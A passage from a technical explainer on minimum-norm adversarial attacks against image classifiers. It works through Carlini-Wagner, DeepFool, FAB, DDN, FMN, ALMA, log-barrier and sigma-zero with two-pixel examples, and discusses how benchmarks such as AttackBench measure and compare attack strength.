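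Carlini and Wagner also apply the argument to f1, but it doesn't fit there, because the cross-entropy for the target is steepest where the target's probability is lowest, which is at the start. A comparison with f7 suggests a different cause. With two classes, f1 and f7 are the same function up to a constant. With ten, they differ only in that the cross-entropy can also be lowered by pushing down classes that are already behind, as in the three-class example. This may account for much of the gap between 4.35 and 3.53, although rounding errors in computing the probabilities could also contribute.

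### Why the margin loss tolerates a large constant

For the two-pixel example, the attack has to

minimise δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(0, 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂)
subject to δ₁ ≤ 0.5 and δ₂ ≤ 0.1

As long as the margin is positive, setting the derivatives to zero gives δ₁ = 1.5c and δ₂ = 2c. Pixel 2 reaches its limit at c = 0.05. After that, only δ₁ increases with c, and the margin reaches zero when 1.5c = 0.2, at c ≈ 0.133. For every larger c, the solution is (0.2, 0.1), the true minimum.

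| c | Size with cross-entropy | Size with margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.133, label unchanged | 0.180, label unchanged |
| 0.2 | 0.188, label unchanged | 0.224, on the boundary |
| 1 | 0.476, label changed | 0.224, on the boundary |
| 10 | 0.510, label changed | 0.224, on the boundary |

The reason is the corner in the loss at m = 0. Brightening pixel 1 beyond 0.7 adds distance without lowering the loss, which is already zero. Darkening it below 0.7 reduces the squared distance at a rate of 0.4 but raises the loss term at a rate of 3c, which is larger whenever c exceeds 0.133. In optimisation theory, such a loss term is called an exact penalty, meaning that above some finite constant the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. The cross-entropy has no such corner, so its solution moves past the boundary as c grows. On a deep network, the exact-penalty property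 holds only around each local minimum, and the threshold for c varies from image to image.

Even if any large c gives the right answer, it is worth searching for the smallest one that works, because a gradient method has to find the corner by stepping back and forth across it. Plain gradient descent on the example, with a step size of 0.01 and clipping to the box after each step, illustrates the problem.

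With c = 10, the first step jumps to (0.3, 0.1), well past the boundary. The loss is flat there, so only the distance term acts, and it shrinks both changes by 2% per step. After twelve of these steps the size is 0.248. The thirteenth crosses back over the boundary, where the loss term acts again and pushes both pixels to white, and the slow shrinking restarts. No later round gets below 0.27, so 0.248 remains the best result, 11% above the minimum. With c = 0.2, the same descent first changes the label at a size of 0.225 and then stays within about 0.004 of the solution.

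Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern on MNIST with Adam. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best over all values of c, and in 98% of cases the distance was within 30%.

### The search and its budget

Trying twenty values of c with 10,000 iterations each takes 200,000 iterations for one picture and one target. Carlini's code tries nine values by default, for a total of 90,000 iterations. It starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies by ten until the attack succeeds, then bisects. If a picture needs c = 1, the search gets there on the fourth value and has five left for refinement. The default search can't go above c = 10⁵, so the attack may fail on a network with a very weak gradient when more search steps would have let it succeed.

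The code saves the closest picture that has the target label over all iterations and all values of c. This limits the damage from oscillation, because a good picture isn't lost when the next step overshoots. The code requires pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, and it restarts from the original picture for each value of c.

Other implementations under the same name search much less. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, fixes c at 1, omits the binary search and runs 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Fifty Adam steps move w by about 0.5, which can take a mid-grey pixel to 0.73 but a pixel at 0.001 only to 0.003. *attack cw*, a reimplementation of the L-infinity version, defaults to five search steps of at most 1,000 iterations. A report that a model "withstood the CW attack" is therefore of little use unless it gives the number of iterations and how c was set.

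### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner also start it from several random points. They draw each point uniformly from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the size of the best perturbation so far. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the starting points are almost as far from the image as the best adversarial example already found. The released L2 code doesn't include these restarts.

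An image file stores each pixel as one of 256 levels, while the optimiser treats brightness as continuous. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem first, then round each pixel to the nearest level. In the two-pixel example, the solution 0.7 lies halfway between levels 178 and 179. Rounding down leaves the margin at 0.006 and the label unchanged, while rounding up takes the margin to −0.006. If rounding spoils the attack, they use a greedy search that changes one pixel at a time until the image has the target label again. This search never failed in their experiments.

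Carlini and Wagner say that rounding degrades the result slightly, but the effect could be drastic for large photographs. Their average untargeted perturbation on ImageNet has an L2 size of 0.32 spread over 268,203 pixel values, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.0006, or about a sixth of one level. If the change were spread evenly, rounding would return every pixel to its original value. The success rates in the paper include the rounding and repair. The released L2 code does neither, so its output may no longer be misclassified after it is saved as an ordinary image.

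### The L0 and L-infinity versions

Counting changed pixels gives no useful gradient, so the L0 attack uses the L2 attack as a subroutine:

1. Allow every pixel to change and run the L2 attack.
2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering the loss, by multiplying the change δᵢ by the gradient of f for that pixel.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.
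4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and repeat until it fails.

In the two-pixel example, the L2 solution is (0.2, 0.1), and the two pixels lower the margin by 0.6 and 0.4. After the attack freezes pixel 2, changing pixel 1 by 0.333 is enough to change the label. Freezing pixel 1 as well makes the attack fail, so it correctly returns one pixel. If it had frozen pixel 1 first, pixel 2 could not have changed the label by itself, and the answer would have been two. The printed rule freezes the pixel with the smallest value of gradient times change. Helpful changes make that product negative, so following the rule literally freezes the most useful pixel. Comparing absolute values corrects this. Even with this fix, the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest set of pixels. Ranking pixels by the size of their change alone, without the gradient,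 gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large.

For L-infinity, putting the norm straight into the objective works badly. It penalises only the single largest change, so descent reduces that pixel while another grows to take its place, and the two keep swapping. The attack replaces the norm with a sum of penalties on every change larger than a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ)

(The printed formula omits the absolute value, without which it would not count pixels that get darker.) The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. Otherwise it stops. In the two-pixel example, the last threshold that works is 0.206 and the next is 0.185, so the true minimum of 0.2 lies between them. Steps of this size leave an error of up to 11% even if the attack solves every subproblem perfectly. Both versions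 choose c by doubling it from a very low value until the attack succeeds.

### Results against earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with their reimplementation of DeepFool, which looks for the nearest wrong label. The fair comparison is with the L2 attack's best case, the closest adversarial image found across all the wrong labels tried. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

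| Mean L2 size | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, best case | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

On ImageNet, the best case is the untargeted result, and the last column refers to the least likely label. DeepFool's estimates were too large by a factor of at least five on CIFAR-10 and nearly three on ImageNet, so relying on them would have greatly overstated how robust those networks were. The new attack was more accurate but typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

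These MNIST figures don't match the earlier table comparing losses, where the same loss gave 3.47 for random targets instead of 1.76. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The earlier table may hold squared distances, which the released code uses internally. The square root of 3.47 is 1.86, which is close to 1.76. Ratios within one table are safer than comparisons between the two tables.

For L0, the best-case attack changed 8.5 pixels on MNIST, against 17 for the better version of JSMA, an earlier attack that adds pixels greedily instead of removing them. For L-infinity, the advantage on MNIST was small: the new attack needed a change of 0.13, against 0.14 for iterative gradient sign, which takes many small steps using only the sign of each pixel's gradient. On CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign did better in the best case, with 0.0078 against 0.0092, contrary to the paper's statement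 that the new attacks found smaller changes on every dataset and in every norm.

### What later attacks kept, and where this one ranks now

Later solvers kept the margin loss more often than the rest of the design. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) kept the loss, κ and the tanh encoding, but optimized the distance and the classification separately. The method uses two copies of the image, one that stays close to the original and one that gets the target label, and gradually forces them to agree. For L2, a simple formula updates the first copy, so only the second requires Adam. The paper reported smaller distortions than Carlini and Wagner's attack in every norm that both attacks covered.

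The attack no longer ranks among the strongest when all attacks have the same limit on computation. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attack implementations with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each by how close its distances came to the smallest found by any attack, with 100% meaning a perfect match. The Carlini-Wagner attack appears in none of their top-five lists, for any norm, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Its L-infinity version is among the five worst on CIFAR-10, scoring 62.5% against 97.6% for the best attack.

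That budget puts the attack at a particular disadvantage. Two thousand passes allow about 1,000 iterations, including the search for c, compared with 90,000 in the released code's default. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten both the search and the individual runs to fit. The ranking therefore shows that the attack uses its passes inefficiently, but not how small a perturbation it finds when it runs in full. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite complaint about comparisons without a limit, which it says give an unfair advantage to attacks that tune their own settings.

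The leading attacks differ from the Carlini-Wagner attack mainly in how they take steps. Nearly all of them normalise or project the gradient, so its length no longer determines how far the image moves, and none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. Smaller steps near the end would also have reduced the oscillation in the two-pixel example. By 2026, Scionis and colleagues had assembled seven minimum-norm solvers for their benchmark, which did not include the Carlini-Wagner attack.

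## Faster solvers that follow the decision boundary

A search over c uses most of its gradient computations on runs whose results it discards. A penalty attack needs c only because nothing else in its objective reflects the distance to the decision boundary. The margin and its gradient give an estimate of that distance, and a solver that checks the label after every step can correct the estimate within a single run.

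### DeepFool

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al.) approximates the network as linear around the current image and applies the distance formula from the first example.

1. For every competing class, compute the margin of the original class over it and the gradient of that margin.
2. Divide each margin by the length of its gradient. The result is the L2 distance to that class's boundary, if the network were linear. Choose the nearest class.
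3. Move the picture perpendicularly onto the chosen boundary.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new picture. Otherwise stop, and multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

The attack has no separate loss and no step size to tune. For L-infinity, it divides the margin by the sum of the absolute gradient values instead, and shifts every pixel by the same amount. Each iteration takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each competing class. That means nine backward passes for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet, unless the attack considers only the leading ImageNet classes.

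DeepFool needs few iterations. On a CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while Szegedy and colleagues' method took more than 50 seconds. The perturbations were about the same size, at 2.3% of the image's L2 norm for DeepFool and 2.4% for the other method.

DeepFool's published pseudocode has no step to keep pixels within the box. Croce and Hein describe the method as projecting onto the boundary and then clipping. In the two-pixel example, pixel 2 is white after the first step and the margin is 0.24. Every later step relies on pixel 2 for most of the planned reduction in the margin, but pixel 2 can't get any brighter. Only 36% of the planned reduction happens, so each step shrinks the margin to 64% of its previous value. The margin goes from 0.24 to 0.154 to 0.098 and never reaches zero.

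The 2% overshoot fixes this only if the loop checks the label of the image with the enlarged perturbation. If the code enlarges and clips the total perturbation before each check, the label changes at the eighth step, with a perturbation of size 0.224. The pseudocode instead applies the overshoot after the loop, so nothing ensures that the loop ends.

DeepFool also has no step that brings the picture back towards the original. For example, if the margin is 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ − 3δ₂², the boundary is curved. If both pixels have room to brighten, the first step goes to (0.5, 0.5), where the label has already changed, so the search stops with a perturbation of size 0.71. The nearest point on the boundary is about (0.12, 0.40), at a distance of 0.42. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say their method is greedy and may miss the optimum. Carlini and Wagner found much smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10, which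 confirmed that it often does.

### Projecting onto the boundary and the box together

The exact L2 solution of Hein and Andriushchenko, which gave (0.2, 0.1) in the first example, avoids the clipping problem. For L1, their method changes the pixel with the largest gradient until it reaches its limit, then the pixel with the next largest, and so on until the margin is zero. For L-infinity, it changes all pixels by the same amount, except those that reach their limits first.

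When the decision boundary is curved, a single linear step can fall short of it or overshoot it. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore run a binary search over the amount of margin that the linear solution has to remove, until the perturbed image lies on the true boundary. The search needs only extra forward passes, but the direction still comes from the gradient at the original image.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein repeats the projection and biases each step towards the original image. It works for L1, L2 and L-infinity, and like DeepFool, it uses the logit margins directly.

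1. Linearise the margins at the current picture and choose the nearest boundary, as in DeepFool.
2. Project both the current picture and the original onto this boundary and the box. If the linear boundary misses the box, go to the corner of the box closest to it.
3. Take a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original's projection is d/(d + d₀), up to a fixed cap, where d and d₀ are the distances that the current picture and the original had to move. Go slightly further than the average and clip.
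4. If the label has changed, save the picture if it is the closest so far, then move it 10% of the way back to the original.
5. After the last iteration, use three interpolation steps to find a closer point on the line between the best picture and the original.

On the curved example, the first step again ends at (0.5, 0.5), but FAB continues from there. With a cap of 0.1 on the weight and no extrapolation, the next four iterations give perturbations of size 0.51, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.45. The gradient at each new picture approximates the nearby boundary better than the gradient at the original, so the search moves along the boundary towards the nearest point.

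Using only the original's projection, which in this example would land at 0.42 on the second iteration, would be unreliable if the boundary were strongly curved. Croce and Hein point out that the linear approximation holds only near the current picture, and the original may be far away. Their comparison on an adversarially trained MNIST model supports the compromise. With the backward step in place, capping the pull toward the original at 0.1 gave a stronger attack than using no pull.

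Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration of FAB. They treat computing the gradients of all the logits as one backward pass, but ordinary backpropagation needs a separate pass for each competing class, as in DeepFool. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's result, because the margin and its gradient scale by the same factor.

### Adjusting a radius: DDN and FMN

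Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an L2 attack from 2018, uses the gradient of the cross-entropy to set the direction of the perturbation and the label check to set its size.

1. Compute the gradient at the current picture, rescale it to a set length and add it to the perturbation, so that the loss for the correct label rises.
2. If the current picture has a wrong label, shrink the radius by a fixed percentage. Otherwise enlarge it by the same percentage.
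3. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius and clip the picture to the box.
4. Keep the smallest perturbation that has changed the label.

Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, however many classes there are. In the two-pixel example without the box, the minimum is 0.2. The search starts from a radius of 1 and changes it by 5% each time. It succeeds at every radius down to 0.204 and fails at 0.194. It next succeeds at 0.2034, because a 5% cut followed by a 5% increase leaves the radius 0.25% smaller. After about 45 total iterations, the smallest perturbation found is within 0.2% of the minimum.

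Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), from 2021, extends the idea to L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. It uses the margin loss in place of the cross-entropy. Until it first succeeds, it sets the radius from the linear estimate of the distance, the margin divided by the gradient's dual norm (the norm DeepFool divides by). Afterwards it works like this:

1. Take a normalised gradient step on the margin loss.
2. After a success, set the radius to the smaller of the best size so far and a slightly reduced current radius. After a failure, enlarge the radius.
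3. Project the perturbation into the ball with this radius, clip to the box, and reduce both the step length and the percentage for the next iteration.

The method has the same drawback as DDN. Both use the gradient's direction and ignore its length, so the steepness of the loss doesn't matter as long as the direction is right. When the direction is wrong, every check fails and the radius keeps growing. The attack then reports a large distance or finds no adversarial example, as it would for a robust model.

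A fixed-budget attack cannot enlarge its search radius. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) studied the standard fixed-budget method for L-infinity, which takes signed gradient steps of constant length and projects back into the allowed range. If the nearest adversarial image lies outside that range, the search often returns to a point it has already visited and then repeats the same steps forever. Stopping at the first repeated point saved up to 96% of the iterations without changing any result. With a budget of 0.15, the two-pixel search reaches (0.15, 0.1), where the margin is still 0.15, and stays there. A minimum-norm solver would enlarge the radius and find the solution at 0.2.

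### Adapting the penalty within one run

The augmented Lagrangian method keeps a penalty term but updates its weight during the run. With m for the margin, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + (max(0, μ + ρm)² − μ²) / 2ρ

Here μ is the multiplier, which plays the part of c, and ρ sets how quickly μ can change.

1. Lower this objective with respect to δ, keeping the pixels in the box.
2. Replace μ with max(0, μ + ρm). The multiplier rises while the label is unchanged and falls once the picture is past the boundary.
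3. If the margin has not fallen enough, increase ρ. Repeat.

In the two-pixel example with ρ = 1 and μ = 0 at the start, exact minimisation gives:

| Round | μ used | Perturbation | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0.164, 0.1) | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.109 | (0.193, 0.1) | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.129 | (0.199, 0.1) | 0.004 |

The multiplier is converging to 0.133, the value of c above which the margin loss gave the exact answer. It gets close in three rounds, while a binary search would first have to bracket the value. But the images approach the boundary from the original label's side, so an attack has to aim for a margin slightly below zero.

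ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack for L1 and L2, updates the multiplier after every gradient step instead of solving step 1 fully. It averages the multiplier with earlier values to limit oscillation, and each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass. Its loss is a logit margin divided by the spread of the logits. PDGD and PDPGD are similar, but treat the penalty weight as a second variable, raising it when the label is still correct and lowering it otherwise. PDPGD adds a separate update for norms that have corners, such as L1.

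Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*, approach from the opposite side. They start from a picture that already has a wrong label and minimise

distance − λ · log(s)

where s is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one. The logarithm makes the objective infinite at the boundary, so the picture can approach but not cross it. Lowering λ lets it come closer.

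1. Add increasing random noise to the original, clipping to the box, until the label changes.
2. Take a gradient step on the objective and clip.
3. If the correct label has returned, average the new picture with the previous one until it is wrong again.
4. When the picture stops moving, or after a set number of steps, reduce λ by 25% and return to step 2.

In the two-pixel example, the exact solutions for λ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are all adversarial, with sizes 0.359, 0.244 and 0.226. For L-infinity, the attack replaces the largest change with a smooth weighted average that favours large changes.

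A single run is long, with a default limit of 3,000 gradient steps for L2 and 25,000 for L-infinity. The method also assumes that the search can reach the nearest adversarial image without leaving the misclassified region that contains its noisy starting image. If another region comes closer to the original image, the search will reach it only by an accidental jump.

On a deep CIFAR-10 network, Finlay and colleagues reported a mean L2 perturbation of 0.121 for their log-barrier attack, compared with 0.239 for Foolbox's default version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST the two were nearly equal, at 1.29 and 1.27. The L-infinity results were mixed. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the log-barrier attack needed a perturbation of 0.096 to change 90% of the labels, while iterative gradient sign needed 0.138. But at the usual budget of 8/255, iterative gradient sign fooled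 the model on 54.9% of images and the log-barrier attack on 48.1%, so the log-barrier attack would have given a higher and less accurate estimate of robust accuracy at that budget.

Finlay and colleagues also say that their attack easily overcomes a softmax altered to give tiny gradients. It did on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its success rate at 8/255 fell from 98.7% to 54.4%, even though the alteration does not move the decision boundary.

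### Sigma-zero: a smooth count of changed pixels

Sigma-zero, presented in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, avoids the repeated L2 runs of Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. It replaces the count of changed pixels with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where σ is a small constant. A term is near 0 for an unchanged pixel and near 1 for any change well above √σ.

1. Compute the gradient of the margin loss plus the smooth count divided by the number of pixel values.
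2. Divide this gradient by its largest entry, take a step and clip to the box.
3. Reset to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ.
4. Raise τ if the label is wrong and lower it if the label is correct. Keep the successful perturbation with the fewest changed pixels.

With σ = 0.001, the two-pixel perturbation (0.2, 0.1) has a smooth count of 1.88, and (0.333, 0) has 0.99. At (0.2, 0.1), the count's gradient pushes the smaller change towards zero about seven times as hard as the larger one. Once that pixel is back at its original value, the margin loss compensates by increasing the change to the other pixel. Each iteration again takes one forward and one backward pass. The smooth count isn't exact because σ is above zero. A threshold that rises too fast can also remove a pixel the solution needs, but lowering τ after a failure means that pixel can be changed again.

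### Comparing the solvers

| Solver | Norms | Handling of the box | Passes per iteration | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | L2, adaptable to others | clips after projecting | 1 forward, 1 backward per competing class | stops at the first crossing |
| FAB | L1, L2, L-infinity | projects onto boundary and box together | 2 forward, 1 backward per competing class | misled where the boundary curves sharply |
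| DDN | L2 | clips | 1 forward, 1 backward | radius grows when the gradient's direction is useless |
| FMN | all four | clips | 1 forward, 1 backward | same as DDN |
| ALMA | L1, L2 | clips | 1 forward, 1 backward | multiplier overshoots or oscillates |
| Log-barrier | L2, L-infinity | clips | 1 backward, at least 1 forward | stays in the region where it started |
| Sigma-zero | L0 | clips | 1 forward, 1 backward | threshold removes a needed pixel |

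None of these solvers can determine whether a local minimum is the global one, so evaluators run them from several starting points or target several wrong labels in turn.

### Which solvers lead now

In their 2025 summary of AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues named sigma-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the consistent leaders. APGD is a fixed-budget attack that adapts its step size. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues turned it into a minimum-norm solver, APGDmin, by adding an FMN-style radius. APGDmin halves its step size at set checkpoints and restarts from the best adversarial image found so far. For L1, it projects exactly onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the box of valid pixel values.

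Scionis and colleagues then used a greedy procedure to divide 12,000 forward and backward passes per picture among seven solvers, choosing whatever improved the combined result most per pass. The shares below include restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels.

| Norm | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | sigma-zero, 71% | PDPGD, 27% | FMN, 2.5% |
| L1 | APGDmin, 75% | PDPGD, 22.5% | FMN, 2.5% |
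| L2 | PDGD, 51% | ALMA, 25% | APGDmin, 24% |
| L-infinity | APGDmin, 62.5% | PDPGD, 29% | FMN, 8% |

The shares don't rank individual attacks, because even a strong solver gets few passes if another finds the same perturbations. This may explain why DDN got none. For someone with enough compute for only one or two runs, the most relevant result is the smallest budget, 4,000 passes, where ALMA got the longest single run for L2 and FMN got it for L-infinity. The pool left out DeepFool, FAB and the log-barrier attack, so the shares don't show how they compare. All the models tested were trained or designed for robustness, and the order of the attacks may differ on ordinary models.

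*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) tested the L1 versions of APGD and FMN, along with an older attack called SLIDE, on ordinary models at fixed L1 budgets of 4 for CIFAR and 20 for ImageNet. APGD succeeded most often on all four CIFAR models, usually beating FMN by about a point or less. On ImageNet, FMN came first. Its lead over APGD was under a point on a convolutional network, but on a vision transformer it fooled the model on 76% of pictures, compared with 63.5% for APGD. Running only APGD would have greatly overstated that transformer's robustness.

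In the study's main experiment, Shirian and colleagues limited how much any single pixel value could change, while keeping the total budget the same. This cap can only remove adversarial images from the set available to the attack, yet a cap of 4/255 raised APGD's success on the transformer from 63.5% to 67.25%. The uncapped search must therefore have missed perturbations that were available to it. The method of enforcing the cap mattered even more, because the clipping problem from the two-pixel example also occurs on real networks. Projecting onto the budget, the cap and the box at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than clipping the finished perturbation.

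The choice of library can affect results more than the choice of algorithm. Cinà and colleagues measured how close attacks came to the best known perturbations on CIFAR-10. APGD scored 90.9% when run from the AdvLib library and 26% when run from ART.

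## Measuring whether the search succeeded

For each picture, a minimum-norm attack returns either a distance or a failure. Evaluators condense this list into one or two numbers, and their choice can decide which attack looks stronger. Suppose two attacks run on the same five pictures, all of which the model labels correctly before the attack:

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
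| Distance found by attack A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Distance found by attack B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | fails | fails |

Four measures are common:

- The success rate is the share of pictures whose label the attack changes. With no limit on size, it is 100% for A and 60% for B. This is mainly a test of the attack, because somewhere in the box there is nearly always a picture with another label.
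- The mean distance is 0.4 for A. For B it is 0.2 over the three successes and undefined over all five pictures. It is useful when every attack in the comparison solves every picture.
- The median distance is the size at which half the pictures have changed label. It is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, counting failures as infinitely distant. It describes a typical picture but leaves out how hard the harder half is.
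- Robust accuracy at a fixed size ε is the share of pictures still labelled correctly under every perturbation tried up to ε. At 0.3 it is 60% under A and 40% under B. It suits an application that sets a known limit on the change.

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues report each attack's success rate with no limit on perturbation size, as a check on the attack's code. Foolbox's version of the BB attack changed the labels of only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under the L2 norm. Other attacks reached 100% on the same models, so the failures came from BB or its code, not from the models' robustness.

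The robustness-perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against every size:

ρ(ε) = share of pictures with d(x) > ε

Here d(x) is the smallest distance found for picture x. It is zero if the model already mislabels the picture and infinite if the search fails. The curve starts at the clean accuracy (the accuracy on unchanged pictures) and never rises. Since every distance found is an upper bound on the true minimum, the measured curve never lies below the true one.

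| Size ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under A | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy under B | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Keeping the smaller distance for each picture | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

B is stronger at small sizes and A is stronger at large ones, so a comparison at a single size could favour either. Someone measuring the model should use the last row.

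### Averages that leave out the failures

Attack B's mean distance is half of attack A's, partly because B's mean leaves out the two hardest pictures, on which B failed. On the three pictures that both attacks solved, the mean is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, a difference half as large as the one between the overall means.

The same bias affects Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses. With random targets and the tanh encoding, the probability difference f2 looked 7% better than the margin loss by its mean, but it failed in more than half the cases. If failures are counted as infinite, f2's median is infinite.

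The results for easier and harder targets make the bias plain:

| Mean distance (success rate) | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f2, probability difference | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f6, margin loss | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

For any one picture, the hardest target needs at least as large a change as the easiest. With the margin loss, the mean change triples from the easiest target to the hardest. With f2, the mean falls because more of the difficult cases drop out of the average as the target gets harder.

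A mean distance should be reported with the attack's success rate. If success rates differ between attacks, a fair comparison uses the median distance with failures counted as infinite, only the images on which every attack succeeded, or the full curve of success rate against perturbation size.

### Targets, clean errors and units

Carlini and Wagner choose the target label in three ways. In the best case for the attacker, they target every wrong label and report the one that was easiest to reach. In the average case, they pick a wrong label at random. In the worst case, they target every wrong label and report the one that was hardest to reach.

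The best case estimates the smallest change that produces any wrong label, which is the usual meaning of robustness. The worst case measures how much change an attacker might need to force one particular label. On ImageNet, the mean change was 0.32 in the best case and 2.22 in the worst case, so reporting the worst case as robustness can make a model look about seven times more robust.

Pictures that the classifier mislabels before any attack enter the average distance as zeros. If a classifier is 80% accurate and its correctly labelled pictures have a mean distance of 0.5, the mean over all pictures is 0.4. Success rates are also ambiguous unless the report states whether they include these initial errors. If an attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 40%, it has succeeded on 50% of the pictures that were correct at the start, but the model is now wrong on 60% of all pictures.

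Distances also depend on the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner measure them on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances are 255 times as large, and on a scale from −1 to 1 they are twice as large. Many models first divide each colour channel by its standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25 for every channel, these distances are four times as large when measured after the division as before it.

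L0 has a different ambiguity. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once even if its red, green and blue values all change. The greedy attack JSMA counts each value separately, which can triple the total.

An evaluator has to say whether the distances were measured before or after rounding to the 8-bit pixel values of an image file. After rounding, the smallest nonzero L-infinity change is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so an image with a smaller reported distance will change when it is saved. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet network with changes of 1/255, altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

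### The area under the curve and the Attack Optimality Index

The area under the robustness-perturbation curve summarises an attack's results across all perturbation sizes, and a smaller area means a stronger attack. Each image adds to the height of the curve until ε reaches the size of the perturbation found for it, so the area up to a limit ε₀ is the mean perturbation size with every value above ε₀ replaced by ε₀. A failed search counts as ε₀ rather than being left out of the average.

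The area alone can't show how close an attack came to the best possible result, which is unknown. AttackBench substitutes the best known result. For each picture it keeps the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found, and the curve for these distances is the attack frontier. The limit ε₀ is the size at which the frontier reaches zero robust accuracy, or in other words the distance of the hardest picture. The attack's score is then

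AOI = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area for the frontier)

where ρ(0) is the clean accuracy. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the frontier everywhere, and 0 means that it found nothing within ε₀. The name Attack Optimality Index (AOI) comes from Scionis and colleagues. AttackBench calls it local optimality, and its mean over several models global optimality. The AttackBench paper prints ρ(ε₀) where the formula needs ρ(0). That must be a slip, since the frontier's robust accuracy at ε₀ is zero by definition.

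For the five pictures, ρ(0) is 1 and the frontier distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so ε₀ is 0.6. The areas are

- attack A: (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.40
- attack B: (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.36
- frontier: (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.34

The index is (0.6 − 0.40) / (0.6 − 0.34) = 0.77 for A and (0.6 − 0.36) / (0.6 − 0.34) = 0.92 for B. B scores higher even though the classifier's robust accuracy at size 0.6 is 40% under B and 0% under A. B's failure on picture 5 doesn't lower its index, because A needed the full 0.6 there, and its failure on picture 4 counts as an excess of only 0.1.

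The hardest picture strongly affects the index. If picture 5 had needed a change of 6 instead of 0.6, ε₀ would be 6 and every failure would count as 6. A would then score 0.99 and B 0.76, although both attacks behaved the same on the other four pictures. A long tail also pushes the scores of all reliable attacks towards 1, so a gap of half a point can correspond to a large difference on typical pictures.

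The index is useful for choosing which attack to run when no particular perturbation size matters. It is less useful for judging a model, because the model's owner needs to know what share of pictures an attacker can get misclassified at a given perturbation size. The index also measures distance to the best known result, so it doesn't show when every attack in the pool has missed the same smaller perturbation.

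### The code counts as well as the algorithm

AttackBench tested its 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. It wraps each model in code that counts forward and backward passes and stops the attack at the limit. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial picture found during the run, whereas many libraries return only the last picture. For a fixed-budget attack, the benchmark searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each picture.

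No attack matched the frontier on every image for any norm, so it is worth running several. Implementation differences explain some of the gaps between libraries. APGD did badly in ART for L1 on CIFAR-10 because ART runs it from five random starting points instead of one, which used up the allowed computation before the search could reach smaller perturbation budgets. For L2 on ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9% in AdvLib, which defaults to a logit-difference loss, and 36.2% in the original code, which used cross-entropy.

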